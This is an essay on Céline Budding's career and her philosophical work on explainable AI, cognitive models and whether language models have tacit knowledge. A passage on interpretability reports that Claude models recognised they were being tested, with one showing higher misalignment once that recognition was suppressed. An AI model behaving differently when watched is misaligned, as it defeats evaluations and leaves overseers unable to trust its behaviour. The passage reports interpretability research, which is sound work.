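# Céline Budding: career and work on what language models know

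## Education, doctoral research and move to government

Céline Budding is a philosopher of artificial intelligence and an AI governance consultant for the Dutch national government. She studies large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and learn from text to predict the next word or word part. Budding asks what would have to be true inside such a model for it to literally know that Paris is the capital of France, as people often say it does. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025), she argues that an LLM can have tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge of a rule that the system does not represent explicitly but that is reflected in the causal structure guiding its behaviour. She developed the idea as a doctoral candidate at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), which awarded her doctorate in November 2025.

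### From neuroscience to explainable AI

Before moving into philosophy, Budding earned a bachelor's degree in liberal arts and sciences from University College Roosevelt, part of Utrecht University, in 2018 and a master's in computational neuroscience from the Bernstein Center in Berlin in 2021, according to her website. Computational neuroscience is the study of the nervous system through mathematical models and simulation. Her master's research led to a paper about image classifiers that already dealt with the opacity of neural networks, the problem behind her later work.

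Opacity is the difficulty of knowing what a trained system has learned and why it gives a particular output. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections with numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are right. Whoever holds the model can read every weight, but there are millions or more, all acting together, and reading them does not show a person what the network responds to. High accuracy doesn't show what a model has learned either. Budding gives the example of a vision model that Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. It classified pictures of horses correctly, but it relied on a watermark that every horse picture in its training data happened to carry. The test pictures came from the same collection and had the watermark too, so good test scores hid the flaw.

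Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show how or why an AI system produces its outputs. For images, researchers often use saliency methods, which produce a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to a network's decision. Researchers had already applied such methods to networks that detect multiple sclerosis and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. But it is hard to know what the correct heatmap for a real scan would look like, so a plausible heatmap can be mistaken for a good explanation.

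Budding, Eitel and colleagues got round this in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (2021) by making images for which they knew the answer in advance. Budding did the work as a master's student, with Fabian Eitel and Kerstin Ritter of the Charité hospital in Berlin and Stefan Haufe of the Technical University of Berlin. The team created one class of images without lesions and another with two small round artificial lesions, each ten pixels across, in the upper half of the brain area. The backgrounds were either slices of real brain scans or Perlin noise, a cloudy computer-generated texture. The team used 42,000 images to train a network to tell the classes apart, 6,000 to validate it and 12,000 to test it. Average accuracy over three training runs was 98.27% on the noise and 94.21% on the brain scans. Since the classes differed only in the lesions,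 an accurate network had to be using them, and a good heatmap should have marked them and little else.

The team ran eight saliency methods and found that the quality of the heatmaps varied strongly between methods and between backgrounds. Guided Backpropagation, DeConvNet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background. Three others (the simple gradient method, one version of Layerwise Relevance Propagation, and PatternAttribution) marked lesions in images that had none, chiefly on the brain scans. The gradient method, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel, scored relatively well on both backgrounds. That version of Layerwise Relevance Propagation did well on the brain scans and less well on the noise, while the reverse was true of PatternNet.

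Two ten-pixel lesions cover well under one per cent of the image, and a popular measure, the area under the ROC curve, gave high scores to almost every method, including those whose heatmaps looked poor. Budding and colleagues therefore relied more on measures of precision, which show how many of the pixels marked by a method belong to a lesion.

The lesions and settings were the same for both backgrounds, which is good evidence that the background matters. But each background also had its own trained network, and the one for brain scans was less accurate and varied more between runs, so some of the difference may come from the networks rather than the saliency methods. The team also tested only one network design and ran nearly all the methods at their default settings. They presented the study as a poster at Medical Imaging meets NeurIPS, a workshop at one of the main machine-learning conferences,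 and urged further tests of this kind before anyone uses saliency methods in hospitals or other safety-critical settings.

### The Eindhoven project

Budding had not planned to take a doctorate. She told Cursor, TU/e's news outlet, in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?* that she had spent her whole master's programming and was "pretty much done with it" afterwards. She had gone back to knitting to get away from the screen. The Eindhoven project appealed to her because it meant working out what existing models do instead of building another one, and because it had clear ties to philosophy. She joined the university's Philosophy and Ethics group in 2021.

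A start-up grant from the Eindhoven Artificial Intelligence Systems Institute, titled "Cognitive models as surrogate models for explainable AI", funded the project. A surrogate model is a simpler model that reproduces the behaviour of a system too complex to follow directly. A cognitive model is a mathematical or computational description of the process that produces a behaviour, constrained by both the behaviour and the underlying mechanism. Cognitive scientists build such models of people and animals, and the grant was for trying the same approach on machines. TU/e's project record lists the project as running from January 2021 to December 2026, with the keywords explainable AI, cognitive modelling, intervention and tacit knowledge.

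Carlos Zednik was her daily supervisor. According to TU/e's *Carlos Zednik*, he studied computer science and philosophy at Cornell and wrote his doctorate at Indiana University on the philosophical foundations of cognitive science. He works on how scientists explain biological and artificial intelligence. In psychology and neuroscience, he examines how models and simulations help to uncover cognitive mechanisms, and in AI, he examines what norms a good explanation of a machine-learning system should meet. Her project fell between these two areas.

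Budding's promotor, the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate, was Vincent Müller. He works on the ethics of AI and on theoretical questions such as whether machines can think, and he wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. TU/e's *Vincent C. Müller* lists him as a professor in Eindhoven from 2019 to 2022. He then took a Humboldt professorship at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and stayed on in Eindhoven as a visiting professor.

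The Berlin study had dealt with image classifiers, but Budding's doctoral work came to centre on LLMs. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, and Budding explains it with the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in". An embedding layer turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, with similar vectors for words with similar meanings. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer weights earlier words by their relevance to the current word and mixes in information from them, so that the vector for "Tower" also carries information from "Eiffel". The MLP layer, a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, changes the vector further. Some researchers think this layer adds information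 the model has stored about the tower, such as its location. Finally, an output layer assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and "Paris" gets the highest. To produce an essay, the model repeats this procedure word by word. Earlier language systems often failed to use words far back in a text and became repetitive or incoherent, and attention made transformers better at using those distant words.

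The model never looks up a written statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris during that sequence. Systems in the older tradition, symbolic AI, do work this way. They follow explicitly written rules, as in Cyc, an expert system with a large pre-programmed store of knowledge. If such a system answers "Paris", a programmer with access can find the statement that explains the answer. Connectionist AI uses neural networks, whose behaviour depends on learned weights. A network spreads each piece of information over many weights and uses each weight for many pieces of information, so there is usually no single place to look for a rule. In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers and AI researchers argued over what this meant for networks as models of the mind. Budding took the notion of tacit knowledge from one of these philosophers, Martin Davies.

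In *Do large language models have conceptual knowledge?*, a description of the project on her website, Budding explains why she studied the models' inner workings. She argues that good behaviour is not enough to credit an LLM with knowledge or understanding, because systems that work very differently inside can give the same answers. For example, one model might connect what it has learned about Paris, while another has only memorised a long list of separate questions and replies.

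Researchers can tell them apart with an intervention, a controlled change to something inside a system that shows what depends on it. Talking to Cursor, Budding imagined altering a model so that it places Paris in Italy, and then asking it about the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. If the model now places those in Italy too, there is some case for saying that it knows something about Paris. If it still places them in France, it may have been handling each question separately. She was as wary of people who call these models intelligent as she was of quickly concluding that they are not. Before putting labels on anything, she said, "We need to study this thoroughly and justify our claims".

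### Talks, doctorate and government work

Budding began presenting the work in 2023. That January, two months after ChatGPT's release, she and Guido Löhr, a postdoctoral researcher in Eindhoven, organised a two-day workshop on the philosophy of LLMs. According to PhilEvents' *Hybrid workshop on the philosophy of large language models* (2023), the first day covered what it could mean for a chatbot to assert or demand something, and the second covered how to explain transformers. The speakers included the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Raphaël Millière and Patrick Butlin.

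Budding's own talks followed the two halves of the project. She presented the one on cognitive models, *Toward Cognitive Models in Explainable AI* (Budding 2023), at a meeting in Belgrade on 20–23 September 2023. In this joint work with Zednik, she proposed that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal structures and computations by which a network produces its behaviour, might give explainable AI the kind of model that cognitive science already has. Zednik lectured online on the same theme for Umeå University in Sweden that October.

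Budding presented the tacit knowledge argument at three events before the article appeared. In her acknowledgements she thanks participants at an early-career workshop at the Ruhr University Bochum, the 49th meeting of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology at the University of Pittsburgh in 2023, and the fifth Conference on Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence at Erlangen, Müller's new university. She presented both lines of work at Erlangen on 15 December 2023. PT-AI's *Programme* (2023) lists her talk on tacit knowledge and a poster made with Zednik, "Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?". A conference paper with the same title as the poster followed in 2024.

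On 13 December 2024, in her final year, she gave an online lecture on knowledge of language in the Umeå series where Zednik had spoken. According to Umeå University's *#frAIday* (2024), she argued that one should attribute such knowledge to an LLM based on its internal processing and representations, not on its behaviour alone, and that there was preliminary evidence for tacit knowledge in existing models.

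TU/e awarded Budding her doctorate on 26 November 2025, with Müller as promotor and Zednik as copromotor. The dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, sets the tacit knowledge argument within a wider account of how to explain what LLMs do. Budding drew the cover, a web of lines with points of light representing a concept such as Paris and its associations. She wanted to avoid the usual robots and strings of zeros and ones.

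By then she had left academic research for government. Her member page at 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of the four Dutch technical universities, lists her as an AI governance consultant at the Rijks ICT Gilde, the central government's in-house pool of IT specialists. The move fits her interests and earlier research. Her website names AI standardization and policy among her interests, and TU/e lists her with I. A. Niet as an organiser for EU-SPRI 2024, a conference on governing technology, research and innovation. *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* (Budding and Zednik, 2024) takes its standard of trustworthy AI from the European Union's ethics guidelines, which require that people be able to describe and control what an AI system does.

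In her new job she helps organisations deploy AI responsibly, including under the EU AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. She told Cursor that organisations already using AI need to know how to use it well, which means avoiding risks and following the rules. She described her doctoral work as very theoretical and her government work as much more practical.

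## Explainable AI and cognitive models, 2023 to 2024

The first half of the doctoral project led to a short paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2024 conference. In it, Budding and Zednik argue that most methods for explaining AI systems meet only one of two requirements for trust, and that cognitive science already has a kind of explanation that meets both. They conclude that explainable AI could benefit from cognitive models. Zednik had made a stronger claim in his Umeå lecture of October 2023, that the field needs these models to promote values such as fairness and robustness.

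### The argument from trust

Budding and Zednik interpret the EU guidelines' demand for description and control as requiring the ability to predict a system's behaviour and to intervene to change it. For example, a bank should not trust a credit-scoring program unless it can predict that the program will treat women and men equally. If a carmaker's engineers would not know how to intervene when a vision module misses cyclists, the carmaker should not trust the module.

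Budding and Zednik then sort the methods of explainable AI into two groups. "Top-down" methods start from behaviour, as a psychologist does, and yield predictions without identifying internal parts to change. "Bottom-up" methods start from the parts of the network, as a neuroscientist does, and identify possible places to intervene, but don't predict how the whole system will behave. A cognitive model, which has to fit both the behaviour and the parts, can support both prediction and intervention. Budding and Zednik think such models would suit explainable AI because the field, like cognitive science, has to explain complex systems that learn from their surroundings. They do not assume that artificial intelligence closely resembles human intelligence.

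### Explaining from the outside and from the inside

Their main top-down example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME explains one output at a time without examining the classifier's inner workings. Given a text, it makes many copies with random words deleted and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model, which adds up a score for each word, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the classifier, L measures how badly g approximates it, π sets how much each altered copy counts, and Ω penalises complexity. For images, patches of similar pixels take the place of words. The result is a short list of reasons for and against the output. If the classifier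 has diagnosed flu, for example, sneezing and headache might count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue against it.

Such a list can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

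Tree extraction, the paper's other top-down example, covers all inputs, whereas LIME's linear model is accurate only near the one input it explains. Researchers record the network's outputs over a wide range of inputs and train a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to reproduce them. The tree can match the network as closely as they like, but a very faithful copy of a large network may be too big to follow.

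Budding and Zednik object that a good imitation may work differently from the original. For example, LIME might indicate that pointy ears matter when a network labels a picture "cat". That explanation could fit all the data even if nothing inside the network represents pointy ears. An engineer who wanted to change how the network classifies cats would then have no corresponding part to modify.

Feature optimization, which Chris Olah and colleagues described in 2017, starts with one unit inside an image network. A computer adjusts an artificial image until the unit responds as strongly as possible, and the resulting image suggests what the unit detects. Olah's team found units sensitive to curves. They also found groups of units, which they called circuits, that detect dog heads. Suppressing or boosting such a unit might change how the network classifies certain pictures.

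The artificial images are often hard to interpret, though, and the method does not show how units work together. Budding and Zednik also point out that a unit may respond to pointy ears without contributing to the decision "cat". This makes their two groups less symmetrical than they first appear, since feature optimization can suggest a unit for an engineer to intervene on, but only the intervention can show whether that unit matters.

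### Two strategies from cognitive science

Budding and Zednik compare the process that a cognitive model describes to software running on the brain's hardware. Researchers can run the model on a computer, compare its output with the behavior of people or animals, and change a parameter to see its effect. They admit that building a cognitive model is still something of a "dark art", but they describe two common strategies.

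The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer called one of these strategies tools-to-theories. A researcher takes an algorithm that engineers already use for a similar task, proposes that the mind uses it too, and looks for traces of it in the brain. Researchers have done this with Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates probabilities by drawing many random samples. The other strategy is functional analysis, a term from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A researcher splits a complex ability into simpler ones, and keeps splitting until each is simple enough to match with a physical part. For example, they might split language learning into learning grammatical rules and learning relations of meaning.

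Neither strategy guarantees a model that people can understand. Budding and Zednik grant that many of the best cognitive models, including many neural networks, are not interpretable. The bank in their example could therefore still learn very little from a model that fits both behaviour and mechanism. Researchers in explainable AI also have to look for simple models, though Budding and Zednik treat simplicity as an advantage rather than a requirement.

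### Induction heads and the sum of three numbers

The paper's two candidates for cognitive models of AI are mechanistic interpretability and causal abstraction analysis. Budding's Belgrade talk had proposed only the first.

Mechanistic interpretability follows the strategy of functional analysis. The paper's example is 2021 work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who wanted to explain how LLMs predict the next word. They isolated one part of that ability, in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the text the model is processing. They then studied the smallest network that showed in-context learning and found what they called induction heads. An attention layer contains several heads, each drawing information from selected earlier tokens (words or word parts). When the current token is A, an induction head finds an earlier A, identifies the token B that followed it, and makes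 B more likely to come next. If a text has already mentioned "Céline Budding", the next "Céline" raises the probability of "Budding".

The researchers also found induction heads throughout the full-sized LLM. When they knocked these heads out, in-context learning fell significantly. This is better evidence than feature optimization provides, because it shows that the behaviour depends on the heads. But in-context learning is only one part of next-word prediction. Knowing about induction heads lets us predict that a model will tend to continue a repeated pattern, but not how it will assess a loan application. Budding and Zednik fault feature optimization for failing to predict overall behaviour, and induction heads are only a first step towards predicting it.

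In causal abstraction analysis, researchers write down a simple causal model of how a network might do its task, search for places in the network that could correspond to the model's variables, and test the match by intervening on both the model and the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this with a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z. Their causal model first computes x + y, then adds z. If the network works this way, some location in it, which they call L1, should hold the value of x + y.

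Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. To test the guess, the researchers also run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and copy the activity at L1 from this second run into the first. If L1 holds x + y, the copied value is 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the activity at L1 made no difference, the output would stay at 6.

One such swap can't show which sum L1 holds. If L1 held y + z instead, the copied value would be 11 and the output 1 + 11, which is also 12. A second run on 4, 5 and 9 distinguishes the two guesses, because the output would still be 12 under the first but 15 under the other. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the causal model to agree for every pair of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs.

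They also tried the method on a harder task, in which a network must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A network built on the language model BERT got 88.5% of test items right, while an older design, a BiLSTM, got 46.3%. Swapping internal activity showed that the BERT network partly followed the tree-shaped logic behind the correct answers, but it revealed no such structure in the BiLSTM.

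This is close to what Budding and Zednik want, a readable model that reproduces behaviour and remains accurate under intervention. However, Geiger and colleagues knew what to look for because the test's creators had used the same logic to produce the correct answers, and nobody has a similar procedure for writing an essay.

### Does trust need both abilities?

In Budding and Zednik's examples, the bank needs a prediction and the carmaker needs a way to intervene, but neither example shows that one user needs both. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Neither kind of trust obviously requires changing the model's internals. Patients trust drugs that have passed large trials even when nobody knows how the drugs work. Control doesn't always require internal changes either. The carmaker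 could retrain its module on more pictures of cyclists, or keep the car off the road.

Budding and Zednik could reply that retraining without knowing the cause is risky, since the horse classifier passed its tests while relying on a watermark. This is a good reason to want causal knowledge when a system will face conditions its tests didn't cover and mistakes would have serious consequences. But it supports a weaker premise than the paper's, which is that both abilities strengthen trust, and do so most when the stakes are high.

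The division of methods is also less clear than Budding and Zednik suggest. Geiger and colleagues list LIME among the methods that intervene on a system, since deleting words is a controlled change to the input. LIME has also helped people improve a system. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, non-experts used its explanations to choose better features for a poor text classifier, which then did much better. The saliency methods that Budding tested in Berlin are hard to place in either group, because many use the network's internal weights to produce a map of the input. Budding and Zednik can answer that they mean interventions on internal parts, which top-down methods do not "typically" support. On that reading, the division is a rough guide to the methods.

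Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw on the paper in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Researchers often contrast mechanistic interpretability with the study of outward behaviour, but Williams and colleagues call this contrast misleading at best, since even a knock-out experiment measures a change in behaviour. They add that behaviour can guide the search for mechanisms from the start, and they cite Budding and Zednik for extending this idea from cognitive science to AI. They recommend careful studies of edge cases and of how a model breaks down, because different algorithms tend to fail differently. They do not take up the argument about trust. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and they would judge a division by how well it serves a given purpose. If they are right, the bank and the carmaker might need different cognitive models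 of the same system.

### Localization and scale

Budding and Zednik themselves had doubts about both candidates. An ability may be spread over many layers, which would make any explanation hard to read. Changing a part such as an induction head might also damage other abilities. It is easy to think of ways to add three numbers, but there may be too many possible causal models of next-word prediction to search. They hoped that tools-to-theories would narrow the choice.

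Later theory has eased the worry about localization. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger and a larger team treat causal abstraction as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability, which brings the paper's two candidates together. Their framework includes swaps that target a variable spread over many units, so a high-level variable no longer needs its own location, though researchers must still guess the right variables.

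Reverse-engineering has proved harder at scale. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models, a goal that still felt "far out of reach". The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of readable features. It expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team did not rule out achieving full reverse-engineering with more time.

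The team's leading example of useful work was an intervention on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system had shown a misalignment rate of 0% in the company's existing tests, but largely because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the internal pattern associated with that detection, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned from this change without having a complete model of the system or being able to predict its behaviour in general.

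Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed course as well. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer faults. The team also increasingly has to investigate why models have misbehaved.

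One of the newer tools translates a language model's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods. An auditor can use such a description to see what a model is representing at a given moment, but it does not set out the algorithm, as a cognitive model would.

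Some researchers are more hopeful about the original goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. He studied neuron poles (the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B, and estimated that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He reported similar results for models with trillions of parameters, but called the essay a working hypothesis and said the figures depend on what counts as one job.

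If the estimate holds, it removes one obstacle to Budding and Zednik's proposed programme. But knowing what each neuron does is still bottom-up knowledge in their sense, and someone has to work out how the neurons together produce the network's behaviour. testingthewaters (2026), a pseudonymous writer who praised Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, noted as a further limit that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques carry over to models whose designs are secret.

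## The argument that language models can have tacit knowledge, 2025

Budding's work with Zednik examined what an explanation of a network should contain. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* asks when such an explanation would justify saying that the network knows something. Researchers who look for facts inside language models often call what they find knowledge, but Budding observes that they don't clearly define the word. She uses the definition of tacit knowledge that Martin Davies developed in 1990 for the neural networks of the time. Davies concluded that distributed networks, which spread information over many units as LLMs do, could not have tacit knowledge. In 2022 Nardi Lam proposed that explainable AI should look for tacit knowledge, but did not show that a neural network could have any.

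### Three grades of knowing a rule

A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule as a statement and retrieves it to produce an answer, as Cyc does. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, and so conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean "cat" and floppy ears mean "dog". If the cats in the pictures also have slitted pupils and the dogs have round ones, the network conforms equally well to a rule about pupils. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule fits better, but even the better rule would only describe the network's outputs.

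Tacit knowledge lies between these extremes, since something inside the system does the work of the unstated rule.

Budding considers two ways to separate tacit from explicit knowledge. The first is how much effort it takes to find the rule. A programmer can read it directly from a symbolic system, while someone studying an LLM needs the tools of explainable AI. The second is whether anybody could describe the internal structure in meaningful terms, even in principle. The same knowledge can be tacit by one criterion and explicit by the other. If researchers find where a network implements subject–verb agreement, the rule behind "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark", the knowledge is tacit by the first criterion because they needed tools to find it, but explicit by the second because they can now describe it. The second criterion fits poorly with the definition of explicit knowledge as a stored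 statement, because a circuit that researchers understand is still not a sentence that the network retrieves. Budding does not choose between the two. Somebody has to find the structure in either case, and her argument rests mainly on the contrast between tacit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule.

### Quine's challenge and the answer from causes

In 1965 Noam Chomsky explained people's command of language by their tacit knowledge of grammatical rules, which most of them cannot state. W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many different sets of rules can fit the same speech. If a speaker cannot state any of these rules, it is unclear what makes one set the rules that guide her rather than rules that only fit what she says.

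Gareth Evans answered with an imaginary language, and Davies developed the answer. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One theory of what its speakers know contains 100 rules, one for each sentence. Another contains a rule for each of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both theories yield the same meanings for the 100 sentences, but they suggest different causal structures. A speaker who works word by word and forgets a name after an injury loses all ten sentences containing it, while a speaker with 100 separate rules could lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine. Learning provides similar evidence, since a speaker who works word by word can learn a new name from one sentence and then understand it in nine more.

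Researchers can intervene on a component of an artificial network and see which answers change, without waiting for an injury. This answer to Quine is one of Budding's two reasons for choosing Davies's account over Chomsky's. The other is that Davies wrote about neural networks, whereas Chomsky wrote about human speakers.

### The Paris and Berlin network

Davies sets three constraints on tacit knowledge. Budding explains them using a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

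Semantic description requires that the network's inputs and outputs represent something. Neither Davies nor Budding specifies what counts as representing something, but Budding thinks an LLM's words qualify because they conventionally refer to things. Describing the inputs by their meaning also reveals patterns, such as that "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of" depend on the same fact.

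Causal systematicity, the main constraint, requires the network's internal processing to match those patterns. In a passage that Budding quotes, Davies asks whether there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" for all the transitions that share a pattern. If a causally systematic network is given three prompts about the Eiffel Tower and three about the Brandenburg Gate, one component handles the first three and another handles the rest. Altering the Eiffel Tower component so that it leads to "Berlin" changes all three Eiffel Tower answers and leaves the Brandenburg Gate answers the same. A network that has memorised its training sentences has a separate route for each of the six prompts, so altering one route changes only one answer. Like Davies, Budding does not require the component to mean anything to a human observer.

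The two networks behave identically on those six prompts. A seventh might reveal which one memorised its answers, because that network has no route for a new prompt. But in 1981 Ned Block described a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, and no question within that length would reveal that it was only looking up replies. Budding therefore wants evidence from inside the system.

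Davies defines causal systematicity relative to a pattern, so a network can be systematic for one pattern but not another. Budding's toy network has a component for each landmark, but perhaps nothing that connects the Eiffel Tower with the Sacré-Coeur. Her example in the Cursor interview was more demanding, because moving Paris to Italy should also move the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. A network could have tacit knowledge of where each landmark is and still fail that test.

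Syntactic structure requires all inputs of one kind to share a property that lets the network recognise them and determines how it processes them. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical properties of an input that determine its effects, not to grammar. In the toy network, the shared property could be a unit that is active whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower.

### The coffee objection

Davies thought that distributed networks did not meet this last constraint. A symbolic system uses the same symbol for coffee every time, but a distributed network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activity that changes with the context, so the pattern in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the coffee inputs, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism, so there is no causal common factor and therefore no tacit knowledge.

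For Davies, the objection was part of a larger argument about people. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, he argues that people's ordinary view of themselves as thinkers with concepts supports the idea of a language of thought, an inner code made of reusable symbols. Connectionism conflicts with that idea, so connectionist models of the mind are in tension with the ordinary view.

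Budding keeps Davies's constraints of semantic description and causal systematicity but weakens the one on syntactic structure. She thinks it is enough for a model to place inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space, which LLMs do in the embedding layer. The idea goes back to the distributional hypothesis of the 1950s, which holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Budding argues that this closeness leads a model to process similar inputs in similar ways, and she cites experiments in which editing one fact in a model also changed its answers to paraphrases. In *Do large language models have conceptual knowledge?*, she had said that Davies's account could explain LLMs "to some extent". In this article she goes further and calls the weaker constraint "functionally equivalent" to the original.

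### Whether closeness is enough

Closeness was already part of the debate in 1990. Davies's objection drew on Paul Smolensky's account of distributed networks, and Smolensky had described the various coffee patterns as having a family resemblance. LLMs have far richer embeddings than those networks, but Budding still has to show that resemblance can play the same causal role as an identical property.

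A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose a network represents each input by two numbers. The Eiffel Tower is (0.9, 0.2) in one sentence and (0.7, 0.6) in another, and the Brandenburg Gate is (0.4, 0.6). The second Eiffel Tower vector is 0.3 away from the Brandenburg Gate vector and about 0.45 away from the first Eiffel Tower vector, so grouping by distance would put it with the Brandenburg Gate. But a unit that responds whenever the first number is above 0.5 would respond to both Eiffel Tower vectors and not to the Brandenburg Gate. The two Eiffel Tower vectors therefore have an identical property, a first number above 0.5, that engages the mechanism.

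Something similar could easily happen in a real model. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both European monuments that appear in similar travel writing, so their vectors should be fairly close, as should those for "Paris" and "Berlin". Budding's constraint is more plausible if "close" means on the same side of a boundary that the network uses. Distance is then only a rough guide to which inputs the network treats alike.

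Closeness in vector space might also lead a model to wrong answers. The sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne discuss a possible case in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a "dumb" variant by Colin Fraser. About a year later LLMs were getting it right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to new human writing or to fixes by hand. They call it "overshadowing" when a familiar text is so dominant that models miss a small change that makes the usual answer nonsense. An altered puzzle probably lies very close to the original in vector space, which may be why the model treats them alike, though by Budding's standard behaviour alone cannot establish this.

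The argument also depends on which layer the closeness is in. Budding locates it in the embedding layer, which she describes as giving each word a vector with information about the word and its context. But in a standard transformer, the first layer gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, although some designs add a signal for its position. Context comes in later, through attention. At the first layer, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" therefore share an identical property, and Budding does not need a weaker constraint. But this property belongs to the word regardless of its meaning. "Paris" has the same first-layer vector in a sentence about France and in one about the Trojan prince. No single vector at that layer stands for the Eiffel Tower either, because "Eiffel" and "Tower" have separate ones.

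Later layers can distinguish Paris the city from Paris the prince and combine "Eiffel" with "Tower", and Budding cites studies of vectors at various stages of processing. But those vectors vary with context, so Davies's objection applies again. Using them also means applying the constraint to something the network has computed, whereas Davies applied it to the inputs. Budding could say that the early blocks prepare the input for the rest of the network, but she would have to say where the preparation ends. Training matters here as much as architecture, since an untrained transformer also has an embedding layer, but its vectors are random.

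The model needs its later layers when a paraphrase does not name the tower. Budding's Eiffel Tower prompts all contain the name. "The iron centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair still stands in" refers to the same building, but no single word in it means anything like "Eiffel". The model has to identify the building from the whole phrase before it can process the prompt like the others. Only an intervention could show whether it then uses the same mechanism.

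### Davies's inference and the look-up table

Budding presents syntactic structure as a separate constraint that connects the other two, whereas Davies derives it from causal systematicity. Schröder's *Knowledge of rules, causal systematicity, and the language of thought* (1998) examines this inference from systematic processing to syntactic properties of the inputs. By this reasoning, if one mechanism handles all the Eiffel Tower inputs and no others, those inputs must share a property that engages it. The coffee objection relies on the same inference in reverse, that inputs without a shared property cannot have a shared mechanism.

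This creates a problem for Budding, who accepts Davies's definition of causal systematicity. If causal systematicity implies a shared property, any causally systematic LLM must have one, and she doesn't need to relax the constraint. An LLM without such a property isn't causally systematic in Davies's sense, however close its vectors are. To keep the full definition and still relax the constraint, she would have to show where Davies's inference fails, which she does not attempt in the article.

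Budding may have an easier solution. Schröder argues that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to support a language of thought. Budding can accept a weak notion, because she does not claim that LLMs have a language of thought. If the notion is that weak, being on one side of a boundary, like having a first number above 0.5, might count as a syntactic property. LLMs could then meet Davies's original constraint, and he would have been wrong to think that patterns which vary with context have nothing relevant in common. Davies could reply that the property must be more than whatever happens to engage the mechanism, because otherwise the constraint would exclude nothing.

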